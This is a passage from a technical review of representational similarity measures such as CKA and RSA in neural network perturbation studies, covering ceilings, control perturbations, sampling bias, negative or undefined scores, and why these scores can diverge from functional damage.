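The agreement between two networks trained from scratch depends on the noise and amount of training data, so it is not a fixed ceiling. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task and measured whether neighbours in one network predict neighbours in the other. Agreement rose as the noise fell, but it did not rise steadily with the amount of data and was lowest near the point where the network has just enough capacity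 to fit its training set exactly.

A derivation for a two-layer linear network gives the correlation between what two runs learn. When signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.17 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many, 0.5 with twice as many, and 0.9 with ten times as many. Agreement between runs also did not track the networks' performance on new data. A ceiling estimated by retraining therefore applies only to the training set and procedure that produced it.

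The ceiling also depends on what counts as no change. Armenta rescaled the units of three trained image classifiers by random factors between 0 and 2 and adjusted the other weights to compensate, so each network still computed exactly the same function. On 25,000 images, debiased CKA between the original and the rescaled layer was 0.90 to 0.94, and Spearman RSA was 0.84 to 0.96. A narrower range of factors would have lowered the scores less. Few perturbations rescale units so drastically, but a score of 0.9 can occur with no functional change. On the same measure, pairs of different architectures scored 0.36 to 0.54.

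### A matched control perturbation

Comparing a score with its ceiling shows how far the score has dropped, but not whether the drop is specific to the perturbation being studied, because almost any disturbance of the same strength would also lower the score. A control perturbation of equal size and random direction helps test this. For an adversarial image, the control is random pixel noise with the same total magnitude. For fine-tuning, it is a random change to each weight matrix with the same norm as the real change. For an ablation, it is the removal of randomly chosen units that carry as much variance as the ones under study.

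The four-input example shows why this is worth doing. The perturbation adds (0, 0, 0, 4) to the responses, a change of length 4. Adding or subtracting 2 at every input also gives a change of length 4. The 16 possible combinations of signs give CKA scores from 0.07 to 1.

| Reference for the four-input example | Standard CKA |
|---|---|
| All 24 orders of the inputs, average | 0.33 |
| 16 control perturbations of equal size, average | 0.52 |
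| The four orders that keep the two classes, average | 0.61 |
| The perturbation itself | 0.85 |
| An exact repeat | 1 |

Eleven of the 16 controls score lower than the actual perturbation, two tie with it and three score higher. The perturbation did some damage compared with the exact repeat, but less than most other changes of the same length.

"Equal size" needs a definition, since a small change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the network. Matching the size at the input tests whether the adversarial direction is special to the network as a whole. If the researcher instead matches how far the activations move at the recorded layer, the test is narrower: whether the geometry changed more than it usually does for a displacement of that length. An adversarial image could easily stand out on the first test and not on the second. A researcher with enough compute should run both,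 and either way the paper should state where the sizes were matched.

### Sample size and missing units

All of these references are estimates, and their accuracy depends on the sample of inputs and units. The best theory so far is for a close relative of CKA, the distance between two centered kernels without CKA's normalisation. *Centered Kernel Distance* proves a bound on the error in estimating this distance. The bound shrinks with 1/N + 1/P₁ + 1/P₂, where N is the number of inputs and P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of units sampled from each network. With 100 units from each network, going from 100 to 10,000 inputs only lowers this sum from 0.03 to 0.02, whereas using 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units from each network gives 0.003. The rate doesn't get worse for complex inputs such as natural images. No comparable result exists yet for CKA.

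Recording only some of the units causes a bias that debiased CKA does not correct. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that when the two sides have independently sampled units, the expected score is roughly the true one divided by

√( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/P₁) · (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/P₂) )

where γ is the participation ratio of the full representation. With γ = 50 and 100 sampled units on each side, two perfectly aligned representations score 0.67. They also give an estimator that corrects for both inputs and units.

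This matters mainly for neuroscience, because a researcher can usually record every unit of an artificial network. It can still distort a perturbation study that saves a random subset of units to limit storage. The clean and perturbed recordings then share the same units, and they score 1 when there is no perturbation. Two separately trained networks do not share units, so a ceiling estimated by retraining would be too low and make the perturbation look milder than it is.

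More data does not correct a biased sample. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that the error from uniform sampling shrinks as the sample grows, while biased sampling converges on the score of a differently weighted representation. If 450 of 500 photographs show dogs, the score mostly reflects how the layer arranges dogs. Shuffling the rows won't reveal this, because the shuffled data contain the same photographs. *Centered Kernel Distance* raises the same objection to zero points from resampling.

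Researchers usually estimate a range for a score by resampling the inputs. The ordinary bootstrap draws with replacement, so some inputs appear twice, and comparing an input with its copy gives a self-similarity, which debiased CKA should exclude. Drawing smaller subsets without replacement avoids this. *Centered Kernel Distance* adds that the bootstrap is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, as it usually is after a mild perturbation. A narrow bootstrap interval around 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that something has changed, and it is safer to compare the score with those of repeated runs.

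### The procedure

1. Choose debiased CKA, or RSA with Pearson or Spearman correlation, and report the numbers of inputs and units.
2. Shuffle the rows of the perturbed matrix at least 200 times. Shuffle within groups if the inputs come in groups.
3. Score the clean layer against the raw inputs and against the same layer with random weights.
4. Measure the ceiling with repeats that contain only harmless variation.
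5. Run several random perturbations of equal size, and state where the sizes match.
6. Recompute all of these scores on subsets of the inputs, and report how far the perturbed score lies from the ceiling and from the controls in each subset.
7. If the paper reports only the best or worst layer, make the same selection in every shuffle, repeat and control.

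## What zero and negative scores mean

A perturbed layer sometimes scores 0 or less, and sometimes the software returns no number. The meaning depends on the measure. Standard CKA cannot produce a score of −0.3. For debiased CKA, such a score suggests that there were too few inputs or that the code has a bug, while for RSA it can be a real finding about the layer.

### Standard CKA is never negative and rarely zero

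Standard CKA can't be negative, because its numerator is a sum of squares. It is 0 only if every clean unit is uncorrelated with every perturbed unit over the inputs used. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses standard CKA to compare language models' hidden states on clean and perturbed text, so its scores can't fall below 0.

With many units, a score of exactly 0 is impossible. It would require the columns of X and the columns of Y to span orthogonal subspaces. Centering makes the N entries of each column sum to 0, so both subspaces lie in a space of N − 1 dimensions. Their dimensions are the ranks of X and Y, so they can be orthogonal only if the ranks sum to at most N − 1. With 500 photographs and 2,048 units, each rank is normally 499, so the ranks sum to 998, which exceeds the limit of 499.

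The score can still come close to 0, because directions with tiny variance add to the rank but hardly affect the score. But strong noise usually doesn't bring it that low. With 500 inputs and a clean participation ratio of 20, strong noise leaves a score of about 0.2, as in the earlier example, because equally strong noise puts all inputs about equally far apart. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend equidistant points as a baseline for their whitened cosine, because such points serve the same purpose as 0 does for a correlation. The same baseline is useful for CKA.

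X and Y can be related even when their score is exactly 0. Chun and colleagues write that the numerator is zero only if the two populations vary independently, but this is too strong for linear CKA. Suppose one unit responds (4, 1, 1, 4) to four inputs before a perturbation and (−2, −1, 1, 2) after it. The correlation is 0, so CKA is 0, yet squaring the perturbed responses gives the original ones. Monroy-Castillo, Jácome and Cao (2024) point out in *Improved distance correlation estimation* that distance correlation, a related measure computed from tables of distances, is zero only under independence.

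### Negative debiased CKA is sampling error

Debiased CKA can be negative even though the quantity it estimates cannot. The numerator of that quantity is the sum of the squared covariances between clean and perturbed units, taken over all possible inputs. When that sum is 0 or close to it, estimates from finite samples fall on both sides of 0.

Related statistics can also have negative estimates. In work on distance correlation, *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) uses the same re-centering step as debiased CKA to build an unbiased estimator. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) notes that the corrected distance correlation can be slightly negative when there is little or no dependence, and that researchers usually treat such values as evidence of independence and may report them as zero. *Centered Kernel Distance* finds that sampling noise can make even estimates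 of a squared distance negative.

Rounding a single negative score up to 0 does little harm, but rounding scores before averaging them biases the average upward. If the true value is 0 in every run and the errors are normally distributed, the rounded scores average about 0.4 standard deviations above 0. It is better to average the raw scores, including the negative ones.

How far below 0 can chance take the score? Over all possible shuffles of the inputs, debiased CKA has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of exactly

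√( 2 / (N(N − 3)) )

whatever the activations are. The reason is that the re-centered tables form a space of N(N − 3)/2 dimensions, and shuffling spreads the scores evenly over all of them. The standard deviation is 0.077 for 20 inputs, 0.014 for 100 and 0.003 for 500.

Debiased CKA also has a lower limit, which for N inputs is −PR/(N − 1 − PR) if all inputs are equally far from the mean and both conditions have the same participation ratio (PR). With a PR of 20, the limit is −0.69 for 50 inputs but only −0.04 for 500. A few inputs very far from the mean in both conditions can lower the limit.

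A score of −0.3 on 500 inputs is therefore a reason to check the data and the code. One likely cause is numerical precision. The usual formula adds and subtracts three terms, which are huge and nearly cancel when the activations have a large mean. This often happens after a rectifier (a function that sets negative values to 0). In 16-bit arithmetic, the remainder may be mostly rounding error. Subtracting each unit's mean first and computing in double precision avoids the problem without changing the true score.

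### Regrouping: a negative score that fades with more inputs

RSA is a correlation between two lists of distances, so a negative score means that pairs of inputs that were far apart before the perturbation tend to be close after it, and vice versa. A negative score can also come from having few inputs, so researchers should rule this out before treating it as a finding.

Suppose one unit responds (1, 1, −1, −1) to four inputs before a perturbation and (1, −1, 1, −1) after it. The unit's responses first group input 1 with 2 and input 3 with 4, then group 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 after the perturbation. The inner product of the two response vectors is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so standard CKA is 0.

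For the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4, the squared distances are (0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0) before the perturbation and (4, 0, 4, 4, 0, 4) after it. Their correlation is −0.5. To compute debiased CKA, we re-center both tables. The clean table then has 4/3 for 1–2 and 3–4, the perturbed table has 4/3 for 1–3 and 2–4, and all other pairs have −2/3. Over the six pairs, the products of matching entries sum to −24/9 and each table's squares sum to 48/9, so debiased CKA is also −0.5.

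Presenting each input 25 times gives 100 rows. The unit regroups the inputs exactly as before, but RSA and debiased CKA both rise to −1/98, or about −0.01. In this example, both scores equal −1/(N − 2), where N is the number of rows.

The −0.5 came mostly from having only six pairs. With four inputs, no pair is close both before and after. With 100 rows, 1,200 pairs are close both times, 1,250 are far apart both times, and 2,500 switch between close and far apart, so agreements and disagreements almost balance.

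### Exchange of spread: a negative score that lasts

In the second example, half of the inputs start as unit vectors at right angles to one another, and the other half start at the origin. The perturbation swaps the roles of the two halves.

The squared distance between two inputs in the first half goes from 2 to 0, and in the second half it goes from 0 to 2. Between the halves it stays at 1. Every new squared distance equals 2 minus the old one, so RSA is −1 for any number of inputs. (With plain Euclidean distances, Pearson RSA is −0.79 for 4 inputs and −0.84 for 100, and Spearman RSA is still −1.)

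With N inputs, standard CKA is 1/(2N − 3), which is 0.2 for 4 inputs and about 0.005 for 100. Debiased CKA is undefined because the inner product between any two different inputs is 0 in both conditions. Removing the diagonals therefore leaves two tables of zeros, and the score becomes 0/0.

| Example | Standard CKA | Debiased CKA | RSA, squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrouping, 4 inputs | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
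| Regrouping, each input shown 25 times | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Exchange of spread, 4 inputs | 0.2 | undefined | −1 |
| Exchange of spread, 100 inputs | 0.005 | undefined | −1 |

The last row shows how much the measures can differ. There, the RSA score comes entirely from each input's average distance to the others, which debiased CKA removes by re-centering. If RSA is clearly negative and debiased CKA isn't, the researcher should compare these average distances before and after the perturbation.

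### Noise alone can produce an RSA of −1

Uneven noise can have the same effect as the more artificial-sounding exchange of spread. In this example, half of the inputs again start at right angles to each other and half at the origin, but the perturbation adds independent noise only to the second half. In a layer with many units, these noise vectors are nearly at right angles to every other vector and have nearly the same length, b.

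Squared distances are still 2 within the first half, but they become 2b² within the second half and 1 + b² between the halves. For b = 0.9 these values are 2, 1.62 and 1.81, which keeps the original order and spacing, so RSA is 1. For b = 1.1 they are 2, 2.42 and 2.21, which reverses the order, so RSA is −1. With 100 inputs, standard CKA falls only from 0.78 to 0.64 as b goes from 0.9 to 1.1.

A slight increase in noise thus lowers RSA from its maximum to its minimum, although half of the inputs have not moved. Diedrichsen and colleagues describe a similar problem in brain recordings. They simulated pure noise that was slightly correlated between neighbouring conditions, then tested which of two models fitted it better. With Pearson RSA, the same model came out ahead in about 77% of the simulations, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased method.

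Their remedy is cross-validated distances, which multiply differences from separate measurements so that independent noise averages out. In the example above, averaging over repeated noise draws would bring the squared distances back to 2, 0 and 1, and the RSA score back towards 1. Schütt and colleagues explain that cross-validated distances scatter symmetrically around 0 when the true distance is 0, so individual distances can be negative. A negative entry in an RDM is therefore unrelated to a negative RSA score.

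### Testing an RSA score against zero

The p-value that statistical software gives for the correlation between two lists of distances is calculated as if the distances were independent measurements, which they are not. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 distances, and the standard formula gives a standard error of 0.014. An RSA score of −0.05 would then lie 3.5 standard errors below 0.

The true spread under shuffling depends on why the distances vary. Some of the variation arises because certain inputs are far from everything else, and the rest is specific to particular pairs. If the first kind makes up a share a of the variance in the clean RDM and b in the perturbed one, the variance of Pearson RSA over all shuffles of the inputs is

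ab/(N − 1) + 2(1 − a)(1 − b)/(N(N − 3))

With 100 inputs and both shares at one half, the standard deviation is 0.051, so a score of −0.05 is ordinary. If outlying inputs account for all the variation, as in the exchange of spread, the standard deviation is 0.10, seven times the naive figure.

A permutation test that shuffles whole inputs can show whether a negative score is lower than expected by chance. The p-value for a negative score is based on how many shuffled scores are at least as low. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* instead counts those at least as high, and its calibrated score sets everything below the threshold to 0, so it would report even a stable RSA of −1 as 0. A researcher who didn't predict the sign in advance can compute both p-values and double the smaller.

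In the exchange of spread with four inputs, 4 of the 24 possible orders give an RSA of −1, so the one-sided p-value is 0.17. With eight inputs, the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. An RSA of −1 is therefore weak evidence with four inputs and fairly strong evidence with eight.

Shuffling tests whether a relation exists on these inputs. A claim about new inputs and new training runs also needs an estimate of how much the score varies across both. Schütt and colleagues address the equivalent problem of new stimuli and new people. They show that simply resampling both factors together counts measurement noise three times, and they correct this by combining three bootstrap variances. With training runs in place of people, the formula is

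variance = 2(variance from resampling runs + variance from resampling inputs) − variance from resampling both

Two representations can be related even if their RSA score does not differ significantly from 0. Statisticians call the permutation test on two distance tables the Mantel test. *Discovering and Deciphering Relationships Across Disparate Data Modalities* (2016) points out that this test can miss some forms of dependence, no matter how much data there is, because of its simple centering.

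### Negative does not mean inverted

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, describe an RSA score of −1 as anti-correlation. The term is accurate for the distances, but readers can easily take it to mean that each unit now responds in the opposite way. CKA and RSA stay at 1 if every activation changes sign, and RSA is −1 in the exchange of spread even though no unit reverses its response.

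Finding an inverted feature requires comparing directions in activation space. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) does this for emotions in language models, including Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It uses CKA to compare how two layers arrange the emotions, and takes a score near 0 as a substantial change in the arrangement. It also finds the axis in each layer that best predicts whether an emotion is positive or negative, and computes the cosine between two layers' axes, where −1 means the axis has flipped. The cosine is only meaningful if the units correspond, as they normally do before and after a perturbation.

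### Zero does not mean that information is gone

An RSA score can be 0 even when the original unit has not changed and everything it encoded can still be recovered from it. Suppose a unit responds (1, 1, −1, −1) to four inputs both before and after a perturbation, but the perturbation activates a second, previously silent unit with responses (√2, −√2, √2, −√2). The squared distances between the responses to each pair of inputs go from (0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0) to (8, 4, 12, 12, 4, 8). The RSA score, which is the correlation between these two lists, is exactly 0.

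Standard CKA can also be close to zero when a perturbation only rescales individual units. Suppose two units respond to four inputs with (10, 10, −10, −10) and (1, −1, 1, −1) before the perturbation, and with (1, 1, −1, −1) and (10, −10, 10, −10) after it. Multiplying the first perturbed unit by 10 and dividing the second by 10 restores the clean activations. Standard CKA is 200/10,001, or 0.02, while debiased CKA and RSA on squared distances are both −0.48.

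Copying a unit has the same effect on the Gram matrix as scaling up its response, so 100 copies count as much as one unit with ten times the response. *Contravariance Theory* proves that such duplication can push the linear CKA between two networks towards zero even though they compute the same function. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA can also come close to zero when all distances have the same order in two representations, which makes Spearman RSA 1. This can happen when the inputs vary along only a few directions.

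Recording too few units from each population can also bring debiased CKA close to 0. Chun and colleagues' formula gives a score of about 0.03 for two perfectly aligned populations with 300 equally strong dimensions when the researcher records 10 units from each.

A low score can also come from rows that no longer match. *How Perturbations Propagate* acknowledges this for perturbed text, where a changed word may split into a different number of tokens and shift all the later ones. A position-by-position comparison then reflects both changes in representation and changes in which tokens are compared. Testing whether the clean information survives is a job for probes and fitted maps, not these scores.

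### A more negative score is not worse damage

A perturbation with a negative RSA score can preserve more information than one that scores 0. Replacing a layer's activity with pure noise destroys all the information and gives a score of about 0, but the two-unit example above scores −0.48 without losing any. In the uneven-noise example, the score drops from 1 to −1 as the noise grows by less than a quarter.

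Comparing −0.3 with 0 is even less meaningful for debiased CKA, because both scores estimate a quantity that cannot be negative. The −0.3 most likely comes from the smaller sample. Regrouping gave −0.5 with four inputs and −0.01 with 100, although the change in the unit was the same.

The sign also means something different in other measures with the same range as RSA. Meding and colleagues mainly use error consistency, which compares the mistakes of two classifiers image by image. A negative error consistency means that the classifiers systematically disagree about which images they get wrong. Meding and colleagues warn that error consistency values are not comparable with RSA scores.

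### Undefined scores

If a perturbation makes a layer give the same activations for every input, CKA and RSA are undefined. The centered activation matrix and the RDM contain only zeros, so both scores become 0/0. The layer's activations no longer carry any information about the input, but this is easy to overlook because many programs return a missing value, which a later step then drops from the average. If 5 of 20 runs collapse in this way and the other 15 score 0.9, the reported average is 0.9.

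Other programs add a small constant to the denominator and return 0, which looks like an ordinary low score. Rounding errors can be worse, because if they leave tiny differences between the rows, CKA and RSA scale up those differences and can return almost any value in their range. The same can happen to debiased CKA in the exchange of spread.

RSA is also undefined when all the distances are equal, which doesn't necessarily mean the layer has lost information. If a layer has a separate unit for each input, all the distances in its RDM are equal, yet every input is perfectly distinguishable. In the uneven-noise example, the distances are all equal at b = 1, where RSA switches from 1 to −1.

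Correlation distance is undefined between any row and a row with the same value in every unit, such as a row of zeros after a rectifier. One such row among 500 leaves 499 distances undefined.

Bias correction can also make a score undefined. Monroy-Castillo and colleagues found that the corrected estimate of distance correlation was often undefined when the variables were nearly independent, because it required taking the square root of a negative number. Debiased CKA avoids this problem because it takes roots only of each table's score with itself, which is a sum of squares. The estimator by Chun and colleagues, which also corrects for sampled units, can be undefined because it can give a table a negative score with itself.

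A researcher can catch most of these cases by reporting, with each score, the total variance of the perturbed activations as a fraction of the clean variance and the number of runs with an undefined score. A variance fraction near 0 indicates collapse, whatever CKA or RSA value the software returns.

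## When a score falls without harm, and when it stays high despite harm

A perturbation does harm when later layers, or a classifier that reads the activations, can no longer produce the right outputs. A lower CKA or RSA score usually accompanies harm, but a score can also fall without harm or stay high despite it. Displacing one input out of 10,000 can bring CKA close to zero, and a layer can lose the only feature a task depends on while CKA stays at 0.99999.

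### When some of the inputs move far away

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) works out how far standard CKA falls when a perturbation moves some inputs by the same distance c in the same direction and leaves the rest in place. Let S be the set of inputs that stay, and ρ their share of all N inputs. The clean activations X are centered.

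1. As c grows, the shift swamps all other variation in the perturbed layer. After centering, Y is effectively c times a single column z, which equals −(1 − ρ) for inputs in S and ρ for the others. The layer then records little more than which group an input belongs to.
2. For a single column, standard CKA is ‖Xᵀz‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖z‖²). The distance c cancels.
3. Let m be the mean clean activation of the inputs in S. The clean activations sum to zero, so Xᵀz = −Nρm. The squared length of z is Nρ(1 − ρ).
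4. ‖XᵀX‖ equals N times the mean squared length of the clean activations, divided by the square root of their participation ratio (PR).

Putting these together gives the limit:

CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / mean‖x‖² · √PR(X)

The product of the first two factors is the share of the clean variance that lies between the two groups. If the groups hardly differed before the perturbation, this share is tiny and so is the limit. The third factor is larger when the clean activity spreads over many directions. The formula includes neither the direction of the shift nor the arrangement of the inputs within each group, although the perturbation left that arrangement unchanged.

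We can check the formula on the earlier example, in which one unit's responses went from (−2, −1, 1, 2) to (−2, −1, 1, 6) and CKA was 0.85. Suppose the fourth response keeps growing. We can take S to be the fourth input alone, because centering removes any shift common to all inputs, so it doesn't matter which group we treat as having moved. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/3, ‖m‖² is 4, the mean squared response is 2.5 and PR is 1, so CKA approaches 4/7.5, or about 0.53.

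### A single outlier

With more inputs, one outlier can lower the score much further. For 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and an outlier whose clean activation had a typical length, the limit is 1/9,999 × 1 × 5, or about 0.0005, even though the activations for the other 9,999 inputs have not changed.

If the outlier moves in a direction that the clean activations don't use, it has to move about 59 times the typical activation length before CKA falls to 0.5. With 500 inputs, about 13 times that length is enough.

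Debiased CKA stays at exactly 1 under the same shift, because the shift changes only the outlier's inner product with itself, and the estimator drops that entry. But debiased CKA falls if two inputs move together, because their inner product with each other grows as c². It also falls if a lone outlier moves far enough along a direction in which the other inputs vary. Spearman RSA barely changes in any of these cases, because it uses only the ranks of the distances, and only 0.02% of the distances involve a given input. A large gap between CKA and Spearman RSA is therefore a reason to look for outliers.

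### Tests on cubes, images and whole networks

Davari and colleagues first tested the result on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centres 1.1 apart, and then shifted one cube in a random direction. CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11. By our calculation, a shift of about 5 halves the score, even though two points in the same cube are typically 13 apart. The effect is large because the shift moves all the points of one cube in the same direction, while the variation within the cube is spread thinly over 1,000 dimensions.

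CKA with a radial basis function kernel also fell, unless the bandwidth was only 0.2 times the median distance between points. Such a narrow kernel is a limited remedy because it compares only very close neighbours, and both Davari and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues found it less informative.

They then used a real network with nine layers, trained to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. A linear classifier could sort the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images with about 91% accuracy. They shifted the activations of one class at a time in a direction that didn't cross any of the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both.

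In the third experiment, Davari and colleagues used an optimiser to find the changes. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further to keep its outputs the same while bringing its CKA map, a table of scores between every pair of its layers, close to a chosen target.

| Target for the CKA map | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
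| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

Average accuracy on corrupted images hardly changed either, going from 66.0% to between 65.5% and 66.0%. Networks could even be optimised to produce maps resembling a Christmas tree or a sword, with an accuracy of 85.3% to 85.7%. These maps used the unbiased HSIC estimator, so debiasing does not prevent this kind of manipulation. In the network whose layers had all become similar, optimisation had moved part of a single class far away from everything else, which is the same change the theorem uses.

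The changes sometimes reduced accuracy more. Making all layers dissimilar lowered it to 84.3% with a radial basis function kernel and to 81.7% with a narrower one. In a vision transformer, it lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 85.2%.

### How often this happens without an optimiser

These experiments show that CKA can change with little effect on accuracy. They don't show that fine-tuning or input noise usually changes it that way, since neither is designed to reach a target score. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA, and that some of the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications. They advise the most caution when the researcher doesn't know how a model was produced, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

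In one well-documented natural case, wide and deep networks showed long runs of near-identical layers. Nguyen and colleagues found that these runs nearly vanished when they removed the first principal component, and later traced them to a few dominant inputs with shared characteristics.

The shift was also harmless only because of its direction, since a shift doesn't affect a later layer whose weights are orthogonal to it. A perturbation that nobody designed won't necessarily be orthogonal to those weights, so a large shift in a real study could well do damage.

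A researcher can check for a shifted subset in several ways:

- Recompute the score without the inputs that moved furthest.
- Compute CKA within each class or group. If a group has only shifted, its score is 1.
- Subtract X from Y, which is possible when the units correspond, and find the principal components of the difference. A shifted subset leaves one dominant component.

### Why small directions hardly count

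The opposite failure has a simpler cause. In CKA, each component's weight is its variance squared, so the largest components determine almost the whole score. If a perturbation deletes the smallest principal components and leaves the rest alone, standard CKA equals

√( sum of λ² over the kept components / sum of λ² over all components )

where λ is the variance of a component.

Suppose ten components have variance 10 each and another hundred have variance 1 each, so the hundred small ones hold half of the total variance. Deleting the small ones leaves a CKA of √(1,000/1,100), or 0.95. Scaling both matrices to the same Frobenius norm gives a Procrustes-based similarity equal to the square root of the share of variance kept, or 0.71. Canonical correlation, averaged over all 110 clean components, is only 0.09 because it counts each component equally.

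Now suppose the layer has the ten large components and just one small one, with a variance of 0.1, which alone encodes whether a film review is positive. A perturbation replaces that component with noise. No classifier can recover the sentiment from the layer, yet CKA is 1,000/1,000.01, or 0.99999. Procrustes similarity is also high, at 0.999. A measure that summarises the whole layer barely changes when a component this small is lost, however important the feature it encodes.

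### The sensitivity and specificity tests

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) evaluates similarity measures by the criteria used for medical tests. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). The paper compares CKA, the Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activity.

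The test of specificity used copies of BERT, a 12-layer language model, trained from different random starts. Corresponding layers of two copies should be fairly similar, but projection-weighted CCA put layer 7 in one copy further from layer 7 in the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better, distinguishing layer 7 of the other copy from layers 4 and 10, which are three layers away. Procrustes distance required a gap of four or five layers.

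The sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and measured how accurately a linear probe could still classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%. A deletion counted as detected once the distance between the original and reduced representations exceeded the usual distance between networks trained from two random starts.

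| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA thus missed most of the loss, partly because of the threshold. Two random starts differ a good deal, so only a drastic deletion exceeds that difference. In a perturbation study, the ceiling usually comes from repeated runs of one network, and if those score 0.999, a drop to 0.95 is easy to detect. Still, a drop of 0.05 can accompany a serious loss.

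Ding and colleagues then replaced the pass-or-fail tests with a rank correlation. From a collection of representations, they chose the one with the best accuracy on a task as the reference. They tested whether representations farther from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy.

| What varied | Task | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Probe for film-review sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
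| Random start and deleted components | Probe for film-review sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences built to defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA was the best of the three measures when the layers differed in depth and the worst when they differed in small components. The Procrustes distance was never far from the best. In the third row, the gap was widest at the last layer, where CKA scored 0.19 and the Procrustes distance 0.47. None of the measures correlated strongly with accuracy in the last two rows. In image classifiers trained from different random starts, both CKA and the Procrustes distance had a correlation of only 0.06 with accuracy on corrupted images.

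Davari and colleagues trained one network on real CIFAR-10 labels and another on random labels, and left a third untrained. CKA scores between the three networks were high in the first two layers, but linear probes on these layers reached different accuracies. Similarity carried over from the input images can explain the high scores, as it did for the random networks in the earlier comparisons of trained and untrained layers.

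### Adding noise to a layer

Noise shows why the same CKA score can go with very different amounts of damage. Suppose a clean layer has 1,000 inputs and a signal with ten equally strong dimensions. The perturbation adds independent noise of equal strength to every unit, with a total energy of r times the signal's. (Energy here means the average squared length of an activation vector.)

With very many units, the noise vectors are again almost at right angles to everything else, so the noise adds r to each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. If we scale the signal's energy to 1, the squared size of the clean Gram matrix is 1,000²/10 = 100,000. Adding the noise gives, to a close approximation,

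CKA = (100,000 + 1,000r) / √( 100,000 · (100,000 + 2,000r + 1,000r²) )

For r = 1, this is 101,000/101,489, or 0.995, even though half of the energy in the layer is noise. With enough units, debiased CKA stays near 1 at any noise level because it excludes the diagonal. With a limited number of units P, noise also affects the off-diagonal entries, and debiased CKA is roughly 1/√(1 + 10(r² + 2r)/P).

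| Noise energy relative to signal | Standard CKA, very many units | Debiased CKA, very many units | Debiased CKA, 4,096 units | Signal's share of variance along a signal direction, 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The last column shows what a linear classifier can still use. Most of the noise lies in directions that carry no signal, so a classifier that reads only the ten signal directions avoids it. When there is a hundred times more noise than signal, both versions of CKA exaggerate the damage, falling to about 0.20 although 80% of the variance in those ten directions is still signal.

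The scores understate the harm to operations that treat each unit separately, such as a rectifier or a threshold. At r = 1, half of the variance in an average unit is noise, and at r = 10 about 91% is. These operations receive this noisy input while debiased CKA is close to 1.

The perturbation also degrades weak features more than strong ones. Suppose an eleventh signal dimension has one hundredth of the variance of the others. With 4,096 units and r = 10, debiased CKA is still 0.88, but the signal makes up only about 29% of the variance along that direction, compared with 98% along the others.

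The location of the noise matters as much as its amount. If noise with r = 1 fell entirely within the ten signal dimensions, it would be as strong as the signal in each of them, and debiased CKA would be about 0.5.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes a related problem with activity that isn't random. It aimed to train networks to solve a task in a new way by penalising similarity to an earlier network. With CKA or RSA as the penalty, a network could drive the score towards 0 by keeping the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the rest with irrelevant activity. The paper therefore penalised how well a linear map could predict the old network's activity from the new one's, because such a map can still recover the old solution when irrelevant activity is added.

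### Why the same function can have different geometry

A network can do the same computation with many different arrangements of its hidden activity, so even a perfect measure of geometry could not determine function. This limit applies to every such measure, whereas problems with outliers and noise could look like defects in particular formulas.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that the hidden geometry of a network with two linear layers can change without changing its outputs. The second layer can undo any invertible stretch of the hidden activity, as Raghu and colleagues had argued. The hidden layer can also carry aspects of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels them.

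A network's hidden activations can vary greatly without changing how well it performs a task. In a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. They also altered a rectifier network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits, so that its activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted class stayed the same for every training image.

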